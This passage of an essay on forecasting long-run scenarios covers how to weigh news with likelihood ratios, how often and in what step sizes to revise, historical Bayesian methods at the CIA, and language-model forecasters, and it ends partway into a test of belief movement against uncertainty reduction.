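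A forecaster who is wary of such a large move should recheck the estimates behind it. If the 1% should have been 2%, the ratio is 5 and the forecast is 55.6%, almost exactly the same as the intuitive forecast. The forecaster should also check that the exemption is in force and will last. Stopping halfway is reasonable if these checks fail, but not merely because the move is large.

It would usually be a mistake to correct every instinctive reaction by running the model's formula backwards. In the model, people pull their estimates towards the middle because they know those estimates are rough. If they are right about how strong news typically is, they can improve on those estimates only by learning more about the particular item. A forecaster should therefore decide which reactions to shrink or enlarge based on the type of event and its two chances, not on how strong the first reaction was.

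The same bias affects what people choose to read. When Augenblick and colleagues let participants buy signals, the participants bought too many weak ones and too few strong ones to maximize their earnings. A forecaster makes a similar choice by reading every story about ministers' visits but never checking whether the operator has applied for a building permit.

### From short tasks to forecasts of many years

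The participants in these experiments answered within minutes, usually knew the rules that generated the evidence, and had no stake in the outcome beyond a small payment. Markets come closer to real forecasting, but the market data cover much shorter periods than a scenario for 2032 does. The main option results cover the last 100 trading days before expiry, about four and a half months. Augenblick and colleagues report that the pattern also holds for longer options, in data that extend to one year.

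Overreaction should plausibly be common at longer horizons, because a typical news item is weaker evidence about 2032 than about next month. But this depends on the strength of the evidence, not the date. A permanent ban on large data centres would be strong evidence even about outcomes six years away, so the risk would be underreaction.

The model also assumes that people notice the news and know whether it should raise or lower their forecast. Long-run forecasters often don't. In the study of AI warning shots, forecasters who took longer to think reversed the direction of their update. When people are unsure of the direction, Augenblick and colleagues expect them to update too little, because they pull their reaction towards no change. Forecasters can also miss news entirely, so the same person could easily overreact to front-page stories and fail to react to a permit that nobody reported.

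The switching point is the result least likely to apply in other settings. It was a ratio of about 1.2 for basketball fans and between 1.8 and 2.1 for people looking at cards, and a forecaster can't infer from these experiments where it lies for news about AI or energy. A ratio of 1.05 is below the switching point in all of these experiments, and a ratio of 10 is above it. Many useful events, including most of the contracts in the data-centre example, have ratios between 1.2 and 2.1, where the experiments give no reason to adjust the estimate in either direction.

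## How often to revise and in what size of step

Even a forecaster who judges single events well must decide how often to revise. Reconsidering the data-centre scenario every morning may mean reacting to noise, but waiting a year may leave an outdated number in place for months. The best evidence comes from a tournament in which volunteers forecast world events and could revise whenever they liked.

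### Habits of accurate forecasters

*Small steps to accuracy* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2020) draws on over 400,000 forecasts that the Good Judgment Project collected on almost 500 questions. The project was the winning team in a forecasting tournament that IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, sponsored from 2011 to 2015. The paper's main analysis covers 515 people who worked alone and revised their forecasts on at least ten questions.

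They measured three habits. Frequency is the number of forecasts a person makes per question, including the first one but not repeats of the same number. Step size is the average size of the changes, in percentage points. Restating is the share of forecasts that repeat the person's previous number. Someone who enters 25%, 25% again, 45% and then 9% has a frequency of three, a step size of 28 points and a restating rate of one in four.

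Atanasov and colleagues measured each person's habits on half of their questions and their error on the other half. The last two columns of the table show how much the error of first and last forecasts changes, in standardised units, when one habit is one standard deviation stronger and the others stay the same. Negative numbers mean less error.

| Habit | Average | Correlation with error | Effect on error of first forecast | Effect on error of last forecast |
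|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revising often | 2.0 forecasts per question | −0.32 | 0.01 | −0.18 |
| Taking large steps | 20 points | 0.45 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Restating the old forecast | 19% of forecasts | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.05 |

Accurate forecasters revised often and in small steps. How often people restated a forecast without changing it had almost no correlation with error on its own, partly because people who restated often also revised often. Among people who revised equally often and in steps of the same size, those who restated more were slightly less accurate.

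The last two columns show that how often people revised, rather than the size of their steps, predicted improvement. People who revised often started out no better than anyone else, but their last forecasts were much better. People who took small steps had better forecasts from the start.

The project's superforecasters, picked from the top 2% each season, made an average of 5.1 forecasts per question, in steps of 11 points. Within this group, those who revised in smaller steps were still more accurate, but the link between frequent revision and accuracy was weaker and not statistically significant. Extra revisions may therefore help less once someone already revises often.

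*Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (Karvetski, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a newer analysis of the same tournament, found stronger correlations with accuracy, 0.57 for small steps and 0.52 for frequent forecasts. However, it multiplied each person's accuracy by the share of questions they had answered, so the score reflects activity as well as good judgement. Accuracy in the previous season was a better predictor than either habit, with a correlation of 0.70.

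### Would smaller steps make a forecaster more accurate?

If the evidence supports 20%, a forecaster who starts at 25% needs to move only five points, while one who starts at 60% needs to move 40. The first will have the smaller steps and the lower error, but the second would gain nothing by moving to 55% instead of 20%.

Atanasov and colleagues tested the effect of step size by recalculating everyone's forecasts with smaller or larger steps. Shrinking every step by up to 30% made the last forecasts as much as 4% worse. Enlarging the steps by 20–30% made the last forecasts 0.3% better. Even people who already took small steps would have gained slightly from larger ones. The simulation scored only the last forecast on each question, so it couldn't penalise needless swings along the way. The same forecasts moved too much on average, according to a separate test of total movement. The simulation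 is still good evidence against telling everyone to shrink their revisions.

Effort and knowledge could explain much of why forecasters who revise often are more accurate. Frequent revisers logged in more, clicked on more news links, knew more about politics and scored higher on open-mindedness. They were still more accurate after Atanasov and colleagues controlled for knowledge, open-mindedness and intelligence, but that analysis didn't control for log-ins or news reading. Revising more often without reading more may therefore do little to improve accuracy.

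People who took small steps didn't seem to work harder, but they scored higher on tests of abstract reasoning. When the analysis also controlled for accuracy on other questions, the link between step size and error fell by about three-quarters, and the link between revision frequency and error fell by about half. A track record therefore shows most of what step size would show about a forecaster. A scenario that resolves in 2032 has no track record yet, so step size is still useful for choosing whom to listen to.

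The project also randomly assigned about half the participants to an hour of training, which made them roughly 8–10% more accurate. Trained forecasters revised about 15% more often, though this difference could be chance, and their steps were 12% smaller, at 19 points instead of 22. The course taught people to start from how often similar things had happened before, and to average conflicting evidence, such as two opposing polls, instead of choosing the one they liked. It never told them to take smaller steps, as Atanasov explains in Scientific American's *How the Best Forecasters Predict Events Such as Election Outcomes*.

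Atanasov and colleagues estimate that smaller steps account for 29% of the training's benefit (interval 9% to 55%) and more frequent revision for 17% (interval includes zero). Because training was randomly assigned, it caused the changes in habits and accuracy, apart from chance. But the experiment did not assign step sizes. If training improved the use of base rates, first forecasts would be better, which would both raise accuracy and leave less to correct. The 29% estimate would then include a benefit that smaller steps didn't cause.

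Another analysis of the tournament supports this reading. *Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) splits forecasting error into bias, lack of information and *noise*, which is variation in forecasts that is unrelated to the outcome. Training reduced error by about 7% among people working alone, almost entirely by reducing noise. A person whose judgement fluctuates less at random will also make smaller revisions without trying to.

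### From three months to six years

Half of the tournament's questions ran for 81 days or less. Superforecasters made about four revisions per question, or roughly one every three or four weeks. For a six-year scenario, a forecaster could keep a similar interval and revise every month, or keep the total at four and revise every 18 months, but the tournament can't show which is better.

The type of question matters too. In 73% of cases, the question had a deadline and ended without the change it asked about. Forecasters could improve on such questions just by regularly lowering the probability as time ran out. On the remaining questions, the link between small steps and accuracy was weaker and not statistically significant, though far fewer people had answered enough of them. If no European site can reach 3 gigawatts before 2031, lowering the data-centre forecast just because time has passed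 would not improve it in the first four years.

Atanasov and colleagues also warn that their results may not apply in fields where large shifts are common. Long-run forecasting may be one of them, since a single decision can triple the odds after months of minor news.

### Every item, a schedule or a trigger

Revising on every item keeps the forecast current but takes a lot of time. If 200 relevant items appear in a year and the forecaster spends 15 minutes estimating the two chances for each, one scenario would take 50 hours. Spending a minute to log each item and holding four two-hour reviews would take about 11 hours.

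Frequent revision can also add noise. Satopää and colleagues estimate that removing noise entirely would cut the error of typical forecasters by about half, twice as much as removing bias would. Suppose a forecaster judges the scenario afresh each month, with an independent random error that has a standard deviation of three percentage points. The forecast will move by an average of 3.4 points a month even if nothing happens. Multiplying the previous odds by the likelihood ratio for each new event avoids this, because the odds stay the same in a month without news. However, any error in the starting probability stays in the forecast.

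A fixed schedule limits the work and makes the forecaster look at the scenario even in quiet periods, when an expected permit may not have arrived, but it can delay updates. If a quarterly review leaves the forecast at 20% and the EU lets giant AI sites skip the grid queue the next day, the forecast will stay at 20% for three months when it should be at 71%.

With a trigger, the forecaster revises only when something important happens. Engineers face a similar choice between triggers and fixed schedules when a sensor has to report a drifting quantity over a connection that carries limited data. *Optimal Causal Rate-Constrained Sampling of the Wiener Process* (Guo and Kostina, 2019) proves that for a quantity that drifts in a continuous random walk, the sensor should report each time the quantity has moved by a set amount. A fixed schedule that uses the same amount of data has five times the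 average squared error. With a trigger, when no report arrives, the receiver also knows that the quantity hasn't moved that far.

The result is for a sensor that measures the quantity continuously, without error or effort. A forecaster has to read the news to know whether a trigger has occurred, and that reading is most of the work. The result therefore supports using triggers for events that are easy to notice, such as a ruling or a signed contract, but not relying on triggers alone.

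### Small items that add up

A trigger based on single events can miss a gradual change. Suppose ten conditionally independent events occur during the year, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.1. One of them would raise the forecast from 20% to 21.6%. Its weight of evidence is 0.4 decibans, less than the smallest change Good thought people could perceive by intuition. All ten together have a likelihood ratio of 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6, which is higher than the supply contract's ratio. They raise the odds from 0.25 to 0.65 and the forecast to about 39%.

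| How the forecaster handles the ten events | Final forecast |
|---|---|
| Multiplies all ten ratios | 39% |
| Ignores each one as too small to matter | 20% |
| Revises after each, rounding to the nearest 5 points each time | 20% |
| Revises after each, rounding to the nearest point each time | 40% |
| Revises after each, with the typical overreaction from the card experiment | 52% |

Ignoring the events and overreacting to each one produce errors of similar size in opposite directions. If five of the ten events had been equally strong evidence against the scenario, the events would have cancelled out and ignoring them would have caused no error, but the forecaster can't know that without keeping count.

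Rounding has the same effect as ignoring the events if the forecaster starts each revision from the rounded number. At 20%, rounding to the nearest five points cancels any favourable event with a ratio below 1.16, and rounding to the nearest ten cancels any with a ratio below 1.33. Some of the restated forecasts in the tournament may have been small changes that people rounded away, though nobody has tested this.

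Forecasters often round their probabilities. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) examined 888,328 forecasts from the tournament and found that about three-quarters were multiples of five percentage points. They then rounded each forecast further, to the midpoint of whichever of seven equal ranges it fell in. Average error rose by 1.9% across all forecasters, but by 40% for superforecasters, whose errors were small to begin with. For the median question, the superforecasters' error rose by 10%.

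These results cover forecasts made an average of 76 days before the question closed, and Friedman and colleagues rounded each forecast once. They don't show how precise a forecast for 2032 should be, or what happens when someone rounds at every revision. Forecasters can avoid repeated rounding by keeping the unrounded number in the ledger and rounding only the published one. Further calculations should also start from the unrounded number. Lewis (2023), in *Use resilience, instead of imprecision, to communicate uncertainty*, points out that rounding a risk of 12% to 10% puts an error of one-sixth into everything calculated from it.

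### A workable routine

A forecaster can combine the three approaches by separating the logging of an event from the revision of the forecast:

1. Log each event when it arrives, with its source, its cause and a rough likelihood ratio.
2. If the ratio is above 1.5 or below 0.67, check the two chances behind it and revise that day, including any smaller events still waiting in the log.
3. Every three months, check the waiting events for overlap, multiply their ratios and apply the result. Then check whether any listed event has failed to happen and whether the passage of time should change the forecast.
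4. Once a year, estimate the probability from scratch before looking at the current number. If the two are far apart, look for a missing event, a wrong ratio or a poor starting probability.

The AI Futures Project also reviews its forecasts quarterly, but this interval is a compromise that doesn't come from experiments. Recording the ratios one at a time also guards against the underreaction to combined evidence seen in the card experiments.

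Suppose the forecast is at 20% and one quarter brings three independent events with likelihood ratios of 1.1 and one with a ratio of 0.9. None of them requires an immediate revision. At the quarterly review, the forecaster multiplies the four ratios to get 1.2, which raises the forecast to 23%. If the EU then exempts giant sites from the grid queue, an event with a ratio of 10, the forecaster raises the forecast to 75% the same day.

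The threshold of 1.5 is also a judgement, and it should depend on what people will do with the forecast. An event with a ratio of 1.5 raises a 20% forecast to 27%. If an investor plans to buy land once the forecast reaches 30%, no single event with a ratio below 1.7 can change that decision, so the forecaster can wait to include such events. But if the forecast is at 29%, a ratio of 1.05 is enough to bring it to 30%, and the forecaster should lower the threshold until the investor has decided.

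## Dividing the work between people, formulas and language models

So far, one forecaster has both judged each event and combined the judgements. Alternatively, people can judge the events while a formula multiplies the ratios, or a language model can do either job or both. Researchers have tried several of these arrangements since the 1960s, with conflicting results.

### People judge and a computer multiplies

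Ward Edwards, who ran the poker-chip experiments, thought people were better at judging a single item of evidence than at combining many. He proposed a *Probabilistic Information Processing* system, or PIP, in which people estimate the likelihood ratio of each item and a computer applies Bayes' rule. *Nonconservative Probabilistic Information Processing Systems* (Edwards, 1966), a report for the US Air Force, describes the main test, which used a fictional scenario set in 1975.

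Thirty-four students learned a 50-page history of this world and took a hard two-hour exam on it. They then worked through 18 sequences of 60 news items from radar, spies and photographic satellites, such as a report that two squadrons of submarines had left Vladivostok. After each item they compared each of five possible wars with continued peace. Every comparison began at odds of 5 to 1 in favour of peace.

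One group gave likelihood ratios, and the computer combined them. The other three groups combined the evidence in their heads. The table, based on lines fitted to the results, shows each group's final probability of war when PIP reached a given probability.

| What people gave after each item | When PIP reached 99% | When PIP reached 95% | When PIP reached 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updated odds | 80% | 67% | 8% |
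| An updated probability | 82% | 71% | 11% |
| A fair price for insurance against the war | 66% | 55% | 13% |

The groups largely agreed on which wars the evidence favoured, but PIP's estimates moved much further. From starting odds of 5 to 1 against war, a forecast needs 27 decibans of evidence to reach 99% but only 13 to reach 80%.

Apart from the multiplication, the groups also differed in how much weight they gave each item. People in the odds group didn't have to remember 60 items either, because they moved a lever up or down from where they had left it, but they moved it less. The PIP group gave seven to nine times as many ratios beyond 2.5, in either direction, as the other groups' revisions implied. Asking people how much more likely an item was under one hypothesis than the other seems to have made them give it more weight.

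PIP's greater certainty doesn't prove it was more accurate. The sequences had no correct answer, so Edwards counted a system as more efficient if it drew more certainty from the same items. By that standard, a system that exaggerated every item would also have done well. Most of the items were close to meaningless, and people tend to overreact to weak signals, so some of PIP's certainty may have come from multiplying many slightly inflated ratios. The designers had also chosen mostly unrelated items, which suited the multiplication.

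A smaller experiment in the same report, where the correct odds were known, is more reassuring. PIP's odds were roughly comparable with the correct ones, sometimes too extreme and sometimes not extreme enough, while people who estimated the odds themselves did far worse. But Edwards mentions an earlier study by other researchers, based on a complicated bombing game, in which PIP did slightly worse than unaided judgement.

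Six of the experimenters first tried to estimate each item's probability under each hypothesis, and found that they couldn't. One item described a cake at a diplomatic reception, decorated with a flag and candied flowers. Changing "flowers" to "edelweiss" makes the item less probable under every hypothesis without making it better or worse evidence of war. Estimating the ratio of the two probabilities directly avoids this problem. A forecaster who prefers to estimate the probabilities separately can avoid it by describing the event broadly, as "a preliminary supply contract for about 1 gigawatt during 2027" rather than as a contract for 1,040 megawatts signed in Rotterdam on a Tuesday.

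Edwards also tested, with eleven of the students, whether the people judging the items should see the running odds. Those who could see the odds moved them only about 65% as far, measured in log-odds, as those who couldn't. They seem to have adjusted their ratios until the display showed a result they liked. Groups of five and six people are weak evidence, but a forecaster can easily guard against this effect by writing down the two chances before looking at the current forecast.

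### The CIA's trials

The Central Intelligence Agency had been studying such methods since 1967. In August 1969 several intelligence officers warned that the Soviet Union would probably attack China within a month, which gave the agency a live test. Fisk, in *The Sino-Soviet Border Dispute*, describes how six senior analysts from different offices followed a weekly procedure through September:

1. Each analyst listed the past week's events that had influenced their opinion.
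2. The lists became one master list of roughly independent events.
3. Each analyst estimated how likely it was that each event had really happened, and how likely the event would be if an attack was coming and if it was not.
4. A version of Bayes' rule revised that analyst's probability of an attack.

The six analysts also gave a direct estimate of the probability of an attack every week, starting between 20% and 85%. No attack came, so the lower forecast was better in hindsight. The calculated probability stayed below the direct estimate throughout for five of the analysts, but was consistently higher for the sixth, who had started at 85%.

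This is weak evidence for the formula because all six analysts were forecasting the same outcome, and any method that lowered probabilities would have looked good.

Fisk values the method more as an accounting system than as a way to forecast better, and doesn't claim that it improves forecasts. Before the trial, analysts accused one another of ignoring crucial facts, and nobody could check whether the accusations were true. Afterwards, the analysts still disagreed, but anyone could see which evidence they disagreed about. For example, one analyst had treated the Soviet premier's September visit to Beijing as irrelevant, while another had treated it as a strong sign that there would be no war.

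The agency's Office of Political Research later used the method in regular reports on three possible conflicts, including an Arab–Israeli war. Schweitzer's *Bayesian Analysis for Intelligence* describes the routine. Analysts submitted items of evidence, each summarised in a sentence or two. A coordinator merged the items the same day, and the analysts rated them separately by the next day. One example was an Israeli minister's remark that the economy was in a state of "war and scarcity". An analyst who gave the remark a 99% chance if Israel was planning an attack and an 80% chance if it was not would raise a 10% forecast to 12%.

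None of the wars broke out during the reporting period, and the calculated probabilities moved towards peace earlier than the analysts' intuition did. Schweitzer admits that the method's predictive value is hard to know until one of the feared events happens. Zlotnick, in *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis*, explains that this problem is general because warning analysts care most about sudden changes, which are rare, so it takes many trials to produce a few informative ones.

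Schweitzer also lists practical difficulties, most of which would arise in any organisation:

| Difficulty | What the office did |
|---|---|
| Sources reported events but rarely the absence of events | Added an item asking how likely it was that only these events would occur |
| The question always covered the next 30 days, so old evidence went stale | Dropped old ratings and recalculated from the starting probabilities |
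| A rating of zero ruled out a hypothesis permanently | Replaced zeros with very small numbers |
| Some analysts chose ratings to steer their own published line | Took names off the main chart and added a separate, signed chart of hunches |
| Some analysts struggled with probabilities | Retrained or replaced them |
| Printing made the reports at least three days old | Didn't use the method in crises |

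The signed chart is a clever solution. It gave analysts somewhere to express a strong personal opinion without distorting their judgement of the evidence.

Zlotnick also raises the problem that some events influence the outcome instead of merely reflecting it. In 1962 President Kennedy publicly warned the Soviet Union against putting strategic missiles in Cuba, hoping to deter the shipments. An analyst might still raise the probability of shipments, reasoning that such warnings are more likely when missiles are on the way.

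The same thing could happen with the data-centre scenario if the EU announced a subsidy for 3-gigawatt sites. A forecaster might think that governments subsidise what companies won't build, and lower the forecast, even though the subsidy makes a site more likely. The correct likelihood ratio includes the subsidy's effect, because the futures in which a site gets built include those in which the subsidy paid for it, but people find that hard to picture. Zlotnick suggests imagining that the odds were even before the event and asking what they would be afterwards. If the answer is 3 to 2, the ratio is 1.5, and the forecast rises from 20% to 27.3%.

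### How good language models are at forecasting

AI systems now forecast about as well as skilled people on the questions that researchers usually test. The newsletter Telling the Future (2026) reports that in July the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI agents were probably statistically indistinguishable from skilled human forecasters on ForecastBench, its forecasting benchmark. In the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting tournament, an agent from the company Preseen came third in spring 2026. Partway through the summer cup, agents held five of the top ten places, including first. The newsletter's author works with Preseen and considers the tournament results more like exhibition matches than strict head-to-head contests.

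The best agents are mostly specialised systems built by forecasting companies. The blog Astral Codex Ten estimated that general-purpose models were only about six months behind, and expected them to match top human forecasters by the end of 2026.

Nobody has shown that this parity extends from short-range questions to forecasts of several years, and it seems to break down on questions about AI. Top human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress year after year. In summer 2026 they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year, and it did. Some experts think these misses are one large correlated error that need not continue. Others suspect that starting from historical base rates works badly for AI, though it works well elsewhere.

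### Whether models revise as human crowds do

A system can make good forecasts from scratch and still be bad at revising them. In *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?*, Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2026) built a test of revision called EvolveCast. They took 203 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, each with at least 100 forecasts. They treated new comments on a question as a sign that something had happened, then searched the previous week's news for the article closest to the comment. This produced 1,613 question-news pairs.

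Yuan and colleagues had a language model answer a forecasting question as of the day it was posted, then again as of the day of a news article, this time with the article's headline. They compared the change in the model's answer with the change in the crowd's forecast over the same period. They used the crowd's forecast as the standard instead of the outcome because a jump to 100% can turn out to be right even when the news didn't justify it.

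The six models did poorly, agreeing with the crowd on whether the forecast should rise, fall or stay the same in 22% to 35% of cases, when random guessing would score about 33%. They usually changed their forecasts too little, and on average their forecasts were further from the crowd's after the news than before. Giving the two best models all the earlier news made them slightly worse. When the researchers asked only for the direction, not a probability, the best model's agreement rose to nearly 49%, so the models had extracted more information from the news than their probabilities reflected.

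I would not apply these results to the agents in the Metaculus Cup. The models tested had between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters, which is very small by current standards. They also gave their probabilities on a scale from 1 to 10, which made small revisions hard to detect. And crowds can be slow to revise their forecasts, so disagreeing with one isn't always a mistake.

### A written belief against multiplied ratios

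*Agentic Forecasting using Sequential Bayesian Updating of Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) describes a more capable system that allows a direct comparison with Edwards's idea. An agent searches the web for up to ten steps. At each step, the language model rewrites a short belief statement with a probability, a level of confidence, the main evidence on each side and the questions still open. The system runs five times on each question and averages the answers.

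Removing the written belief lowered the accuracy score on 400 past ForecastBench questions by 5.1 points out of 100, while removing web search lowered it by 3.4. In a later version of the paper, the written belief helped only two of three models.

Murphy then tried replacing the model's own revisions with Bayes' rule. A model read the results of each search twice, once assuming the answer to the question was yes and once assuming it was no. Each time, it rated from 0 to 10 how typical the results looked. The formula added 0.5 to each rating, to avoid zeros, and divided one by the other. Ratings of 8 and 5, for example, gave a likelihood ratio of 8.5/5.5, or about 1.5.

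The formula also reduced the weight of the evidence by raising every ratio to a power below 1. Murphy chose the power that worked best on the test questions. All the methods used the same search results for 80 questions. On the scale below, always answering 50% would score 50 and perfect forecasts would score 100.

| Method | Best power | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the starting probability | – | 63.1 |
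| Multiply ratios, judging each search alone | 0.05 | 63.1 |
| Multiply ratios, judging a summary of each search in light of earlier evidence | 0.35 | 65.7 |
| Running written belief | – | 70.4 |

Multiplying the ratios improved on the starting probability by only about a third as much as the written belief did. Raising each ratio to the power of 0.35 reduces a ratio of 2 to 1.27. That reduction would be about right if every fact turned up in three separate searches, though it would also correct for ratings that were too extreme. A power of 0.05 makes the formula ignore almost all the evidence.

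The comparison is exploratory and covers only 80 questions. Choosing the power on the same questions should have helped the multiplied ratios, which makes their poor result more convincing. However, the ratings came from Flash, a weaker model than the Gemini 3.1 Pro that Murphy used for most of the original experiments. If Pro also wrote the beliefs in this comparison, part of the gap is due to the difference between the models rather than the methods.

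In one of Murphy's examples, keeping a written belief let a language model reconsider evidence it had already seen. The question was whether the website WorldAtlas would display the name "Gulf of America" before July 2025. In one run, the model raised its probability to 65% after finding the US president's order to rename the Gulf of Mexico, then kept it there through seven search steps. Just before submitting its answer, it connected two details from earlier in the search, which suggested that the site used fixed map images that someone would have to redraw by hand. It lowered its probability to 28%, and the name did not appear. A formula that had already multiplied in those details separately would not have revisited them.

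The example also shows how unstable this kind of reasoning is. That point was missing from the other four runs, and the average of all five was 57%. Anyone using a model this way should run it several times and read the reasons as well as the numbers.

### Conditional questions

Estimating a likelihood ratio means answering two conditional questions, and language models may be weak at those. Astral Codex Ten reports that the Forecasting Research Institute had tested AI systems about a year earlier on conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock-market crash. The systems did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions and seemed not to fully understand what the condition meant.

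The experts interviewed for the blog expect models to improve gradually. They thought models were still worse than top superforecasters on these questions, and wouldn't guess how models compare with an average smart person. They also said that telling a model to assume fast AI progress doesn't work, because the model raises its answers to all AI-related questions without working out what the assumption implies. A model that does this would also give poor ratios.

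The institute is preparing a new benchmark of conditional forecasts. It is also using Freeciv, a free version of the strategy game *Civilization*, to test whether models can tell a cause from a correlation. Researchers can measure the true effect of a change by loading a saved game, changing one thing and playing on many times. The game might show how much accuracy models lose when a question becomes conditional or causal, but it can't show how well they forecast the real world.

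### Why the two results differ

The 1966 and 2026 experiments measured success differently. PIP did best in 1966 because it was more certain than its rivals. Edwards could not score his groups against real outcomes, and PIP's lead might have been smaller if he had. Murphy's written beliefs did best in 2026 because they were closer to what happened.

The evidence also differed. Edwards's students judged short items that the designers had kept unrelated, while Murphy's model judged pages of search results, averaging about 7,600 characters, from searches it chose based on earlier results. Such results overlap heavily, so multiplying their likelihood ratios counts some evidence more than once.

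The judges' abilities also matter. The students, who had about 16 hours of training, could suppose that a war was coming but were too cautious when revising the overall odds. A language model can reread everything it has collected before giving a probability, so it gains less from having a formula combine the evidence. It may also be worse at making the suppositions the formula depends on.

The experiments support telling a judge which facts have already been counted, but not the current forecast. With Murphy's best formula, the judging model received a summary of the earlier evidence with the current probability removed. Edwards similarly recommended hiding the running odds.

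### Who should do what

Multiplying human judgements suits a scenario like the European data centre. A few dozen important events may occur over six years, a person can describe each one separately, and someone in 2031 will need to know why the forecast moved in 2027. The CIA's procedure was too slow for a crisis but would be fast enough for a quarterly review. A written belief from a language model suits questions that depend on a lot of overlapping text and resolve within weeks, especially when there are too many questions for people to follow.

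For the data-centre scenario, a language model could search for news, trace each report to its source and suggest entries for the ledger. Two people could then estimate the chances separately without seeing the current forecast, and a spreadsheet could multiply the ratios. People who know the subject should state the scenario and its alternatives because, as Edwards points out, PIP can evaluate hypotheses but can't invent them. A language model can suggest alternatives, but a person has to decide which ones to include.

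Every quarter, the forecaster could ask a model for its own forecast without showing it the ledger's result. Suppose the ledger gives 21% at the end of 2027, and five runs of the model average 35%. The model's odds are about twice as high, so the forecaster should look for what explains the difference. If the model's written beliefs include a land purchase that is missing from the ledger, the forecaster should add it to the ledger. If the two supply contracts are treated as independent in those beliefs, the ledger's figure is probably better. Averaging the two forecasts immediately would give 28% without correcting the mistake.

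## Checking a record of revisions for overreaction

Suppose that by the spring of 2028 the data-centre forecaster's six successive reviews have given 20, 40, 20, 40, 20 and 35%. This looks like overreaction, but the news may have swung back and forth too, and nobody will know before 2032 whether the scenario comes true. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2021) provides a test that requires neither the outcome nor any judgement of the news.

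### Movement and uncertainty

The test compares *movement* with *uncertainty reduction*. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in the forecast. Uncertainty reduction is the fall in p(1 − p), the measure of uncertainty used earlier to rank indicators. For a rational forecaster, the two are equal on average over any period, whatever kind of news arrives.

The proof is short. Let p be today's forecast and p′ the next one. Over this one step, movement minus uncertainty reduction is

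(p′ − p)² − [p(1 − p) − p′(1 − p′)]

The squares of p′ cancel, and the rest simplifies to

(2p − 1)(p − p′)

The forecaster already knows p, so only p′ can vary. Today's probability must equal the average of tomorrow's possible values, so p − p′ averages zero, and so does the whole expression. Adding up the steps extends the result to any period.

For the grid contract, the forecast has a 36% chance of rising from 20% to 33.3%, a squared change of 0.0178, and a 64% chance of falling to 12.5%, a squared change of 0.0056. The probability-weighted average of the squared changes is 0.01, which equals the expected fall in uncertainty, from 0.16 to 0.15.

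When the scenario resolves, the forecast goes to 0% or 100% and no uncertainty remains. A 20% forecast followed until then should therefore have an expected movement of 0.16, the same as four 20-point swings. The timing of the news doesn't change the expected movement. If the forecaster learns nothing until the last day, there is a 20% chance of an 80-point jump (0.64) and an 80% chance of a 20-point drop (0.04), which again average 0.16.

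### What the swings suggest

The table applies the test to the forecaster's record. A negative number in the third column means that uncertainty rose.

| Change in the forecast | Movement | Uncertainty reduction | Excess movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% to 40%, twice | 0.08 | −0.16 | 0.24 |
| 40% to 20%, twice | 0.08 | 0.16 | −0.08 |
| 20% to 35%, once | 0.0225 | −0.0675 | 0.09 |
| Whole record | 0.1825 | −0.0675 | 0.25 |

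In just over a year, the forecast has moved more than it should move on average in six years, and the forecaster is less certain than at the start. The excess comes from the moves towards 50%. Someone who gives too much weight to news, or too little to the previous forecast, will tend to make too many of these moves.

One record is still weak evidence. A single jump from 20% to 62% would produce the same excess of 0.25, and under the averaging rule a rational forecaster has up to a 32% chance of making a jump that large. One record is enough to reject rationality only if its total movement is very large. By Augenblick and Rabin's formula, someone who starts at 20% and revises rationally has at most a 5% chance of a total movement above 2.18, or about 54 swings of 20 points. The formula is conservative. For a forecast that starts at 50%, it gives a limit of 2.69, while their numerical work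 suggests that the true limit is about 1.3. The total movement from the five changes in this record is far below all of these limits.

A record with little movement proves even less. Suppose a forecaster assumes a constant hazard rate, revises every month and hears nothing until the scenario fails at the end of 2032. The total movement will be less than 0.001. This doesn't indicate underreaction, because the average movement of 0.16 comes almost entirely from the futures in which a site does reach 3 gigawatts and the forecast jumps to 100%.

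The practical version of the test pools many records and checks whether the average excess differs from zero. Augenblick and Rabin suggest using it only when the total movement is at least 3, which would require about 19 forecasts that start at 20% and continue until the outcome is known. Even then, the test can easily miss a moderate bias. They simulated forecasters who started at 50% and gave every signal 1.2 times its proper weight. The test detected this bias 23% of the time with 30 complete records and 62% of the time with 100.

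Random error also adds movement. If each forecast contains an independent error with variance σ², each step adds 2σ² on average. The forecaster in the earlier example, who judges the scenario afresh every month with a standard deviation of three points, adds 0.0018 a month, or 0.13 over six years. This nearly doubles the expected movement. The test can't separate this noise from overreaction to news, but a forecaster would want to fix either one.

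Passing the test also doesn't prove good judgement. Someone who never reads about the grid can pass, because their forecasts match those of a rational person without that information.

### Forecasters and betting markets

In the working version of their paper, Augenblick and Rabin (2019) applied the test to forecasts from the Good Judgment Project, whose data also supplied the evidence on small steps. Their sample contains almost 600,000 forecasts by 3,408 people on 291 geopolitical questions. Movement exceeded uncertainty reduction by 20%, and 64% of the forecasters moved too much. Random error could explain this only if it had a standard deviation of about 13 percentage points for forecasts near 50%, which Augenblick and Rabin consider implausible.

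For the data-centre scenario, movement that was 20% too high would be 0.19 instead of 0.16. This difference is less than one extra 20-point swing in six years, so nobody could detect it in a single record.

Forecasters who revise their probabilities too much seem to do so consistently. The correlation between a forecaster's excess movement in the first and second halves of a year was 0.23, and 0.71 among people who made more forecasts than average. Forecasters can therefore test their revisions on dozens of short-run questions to learn something about how they are likely to revise a forecast for 2032.

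Betting markets did better on average. In 7.4 million prices from the betting exchange Betfair, covering about 286,000 sporting events, movement was 4.6% too high. When Augenblick and Rabin dropped the smallest trades, the excess shrank to 1.2%, though it was still 16% for American football. A baseball website's formula for the chance of winning showed 7% too little movement. The formula relies on similar games from about the previous ten years, so its probabilities can move too little if a late lead has become safer since then.

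A good average can hide errors that cancel. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler found such errors in sports prices, which moved too much early in games and too little near the end. Someone forecasting a long-run scenario should therefore test the early years separately.

### How many revisions to expect

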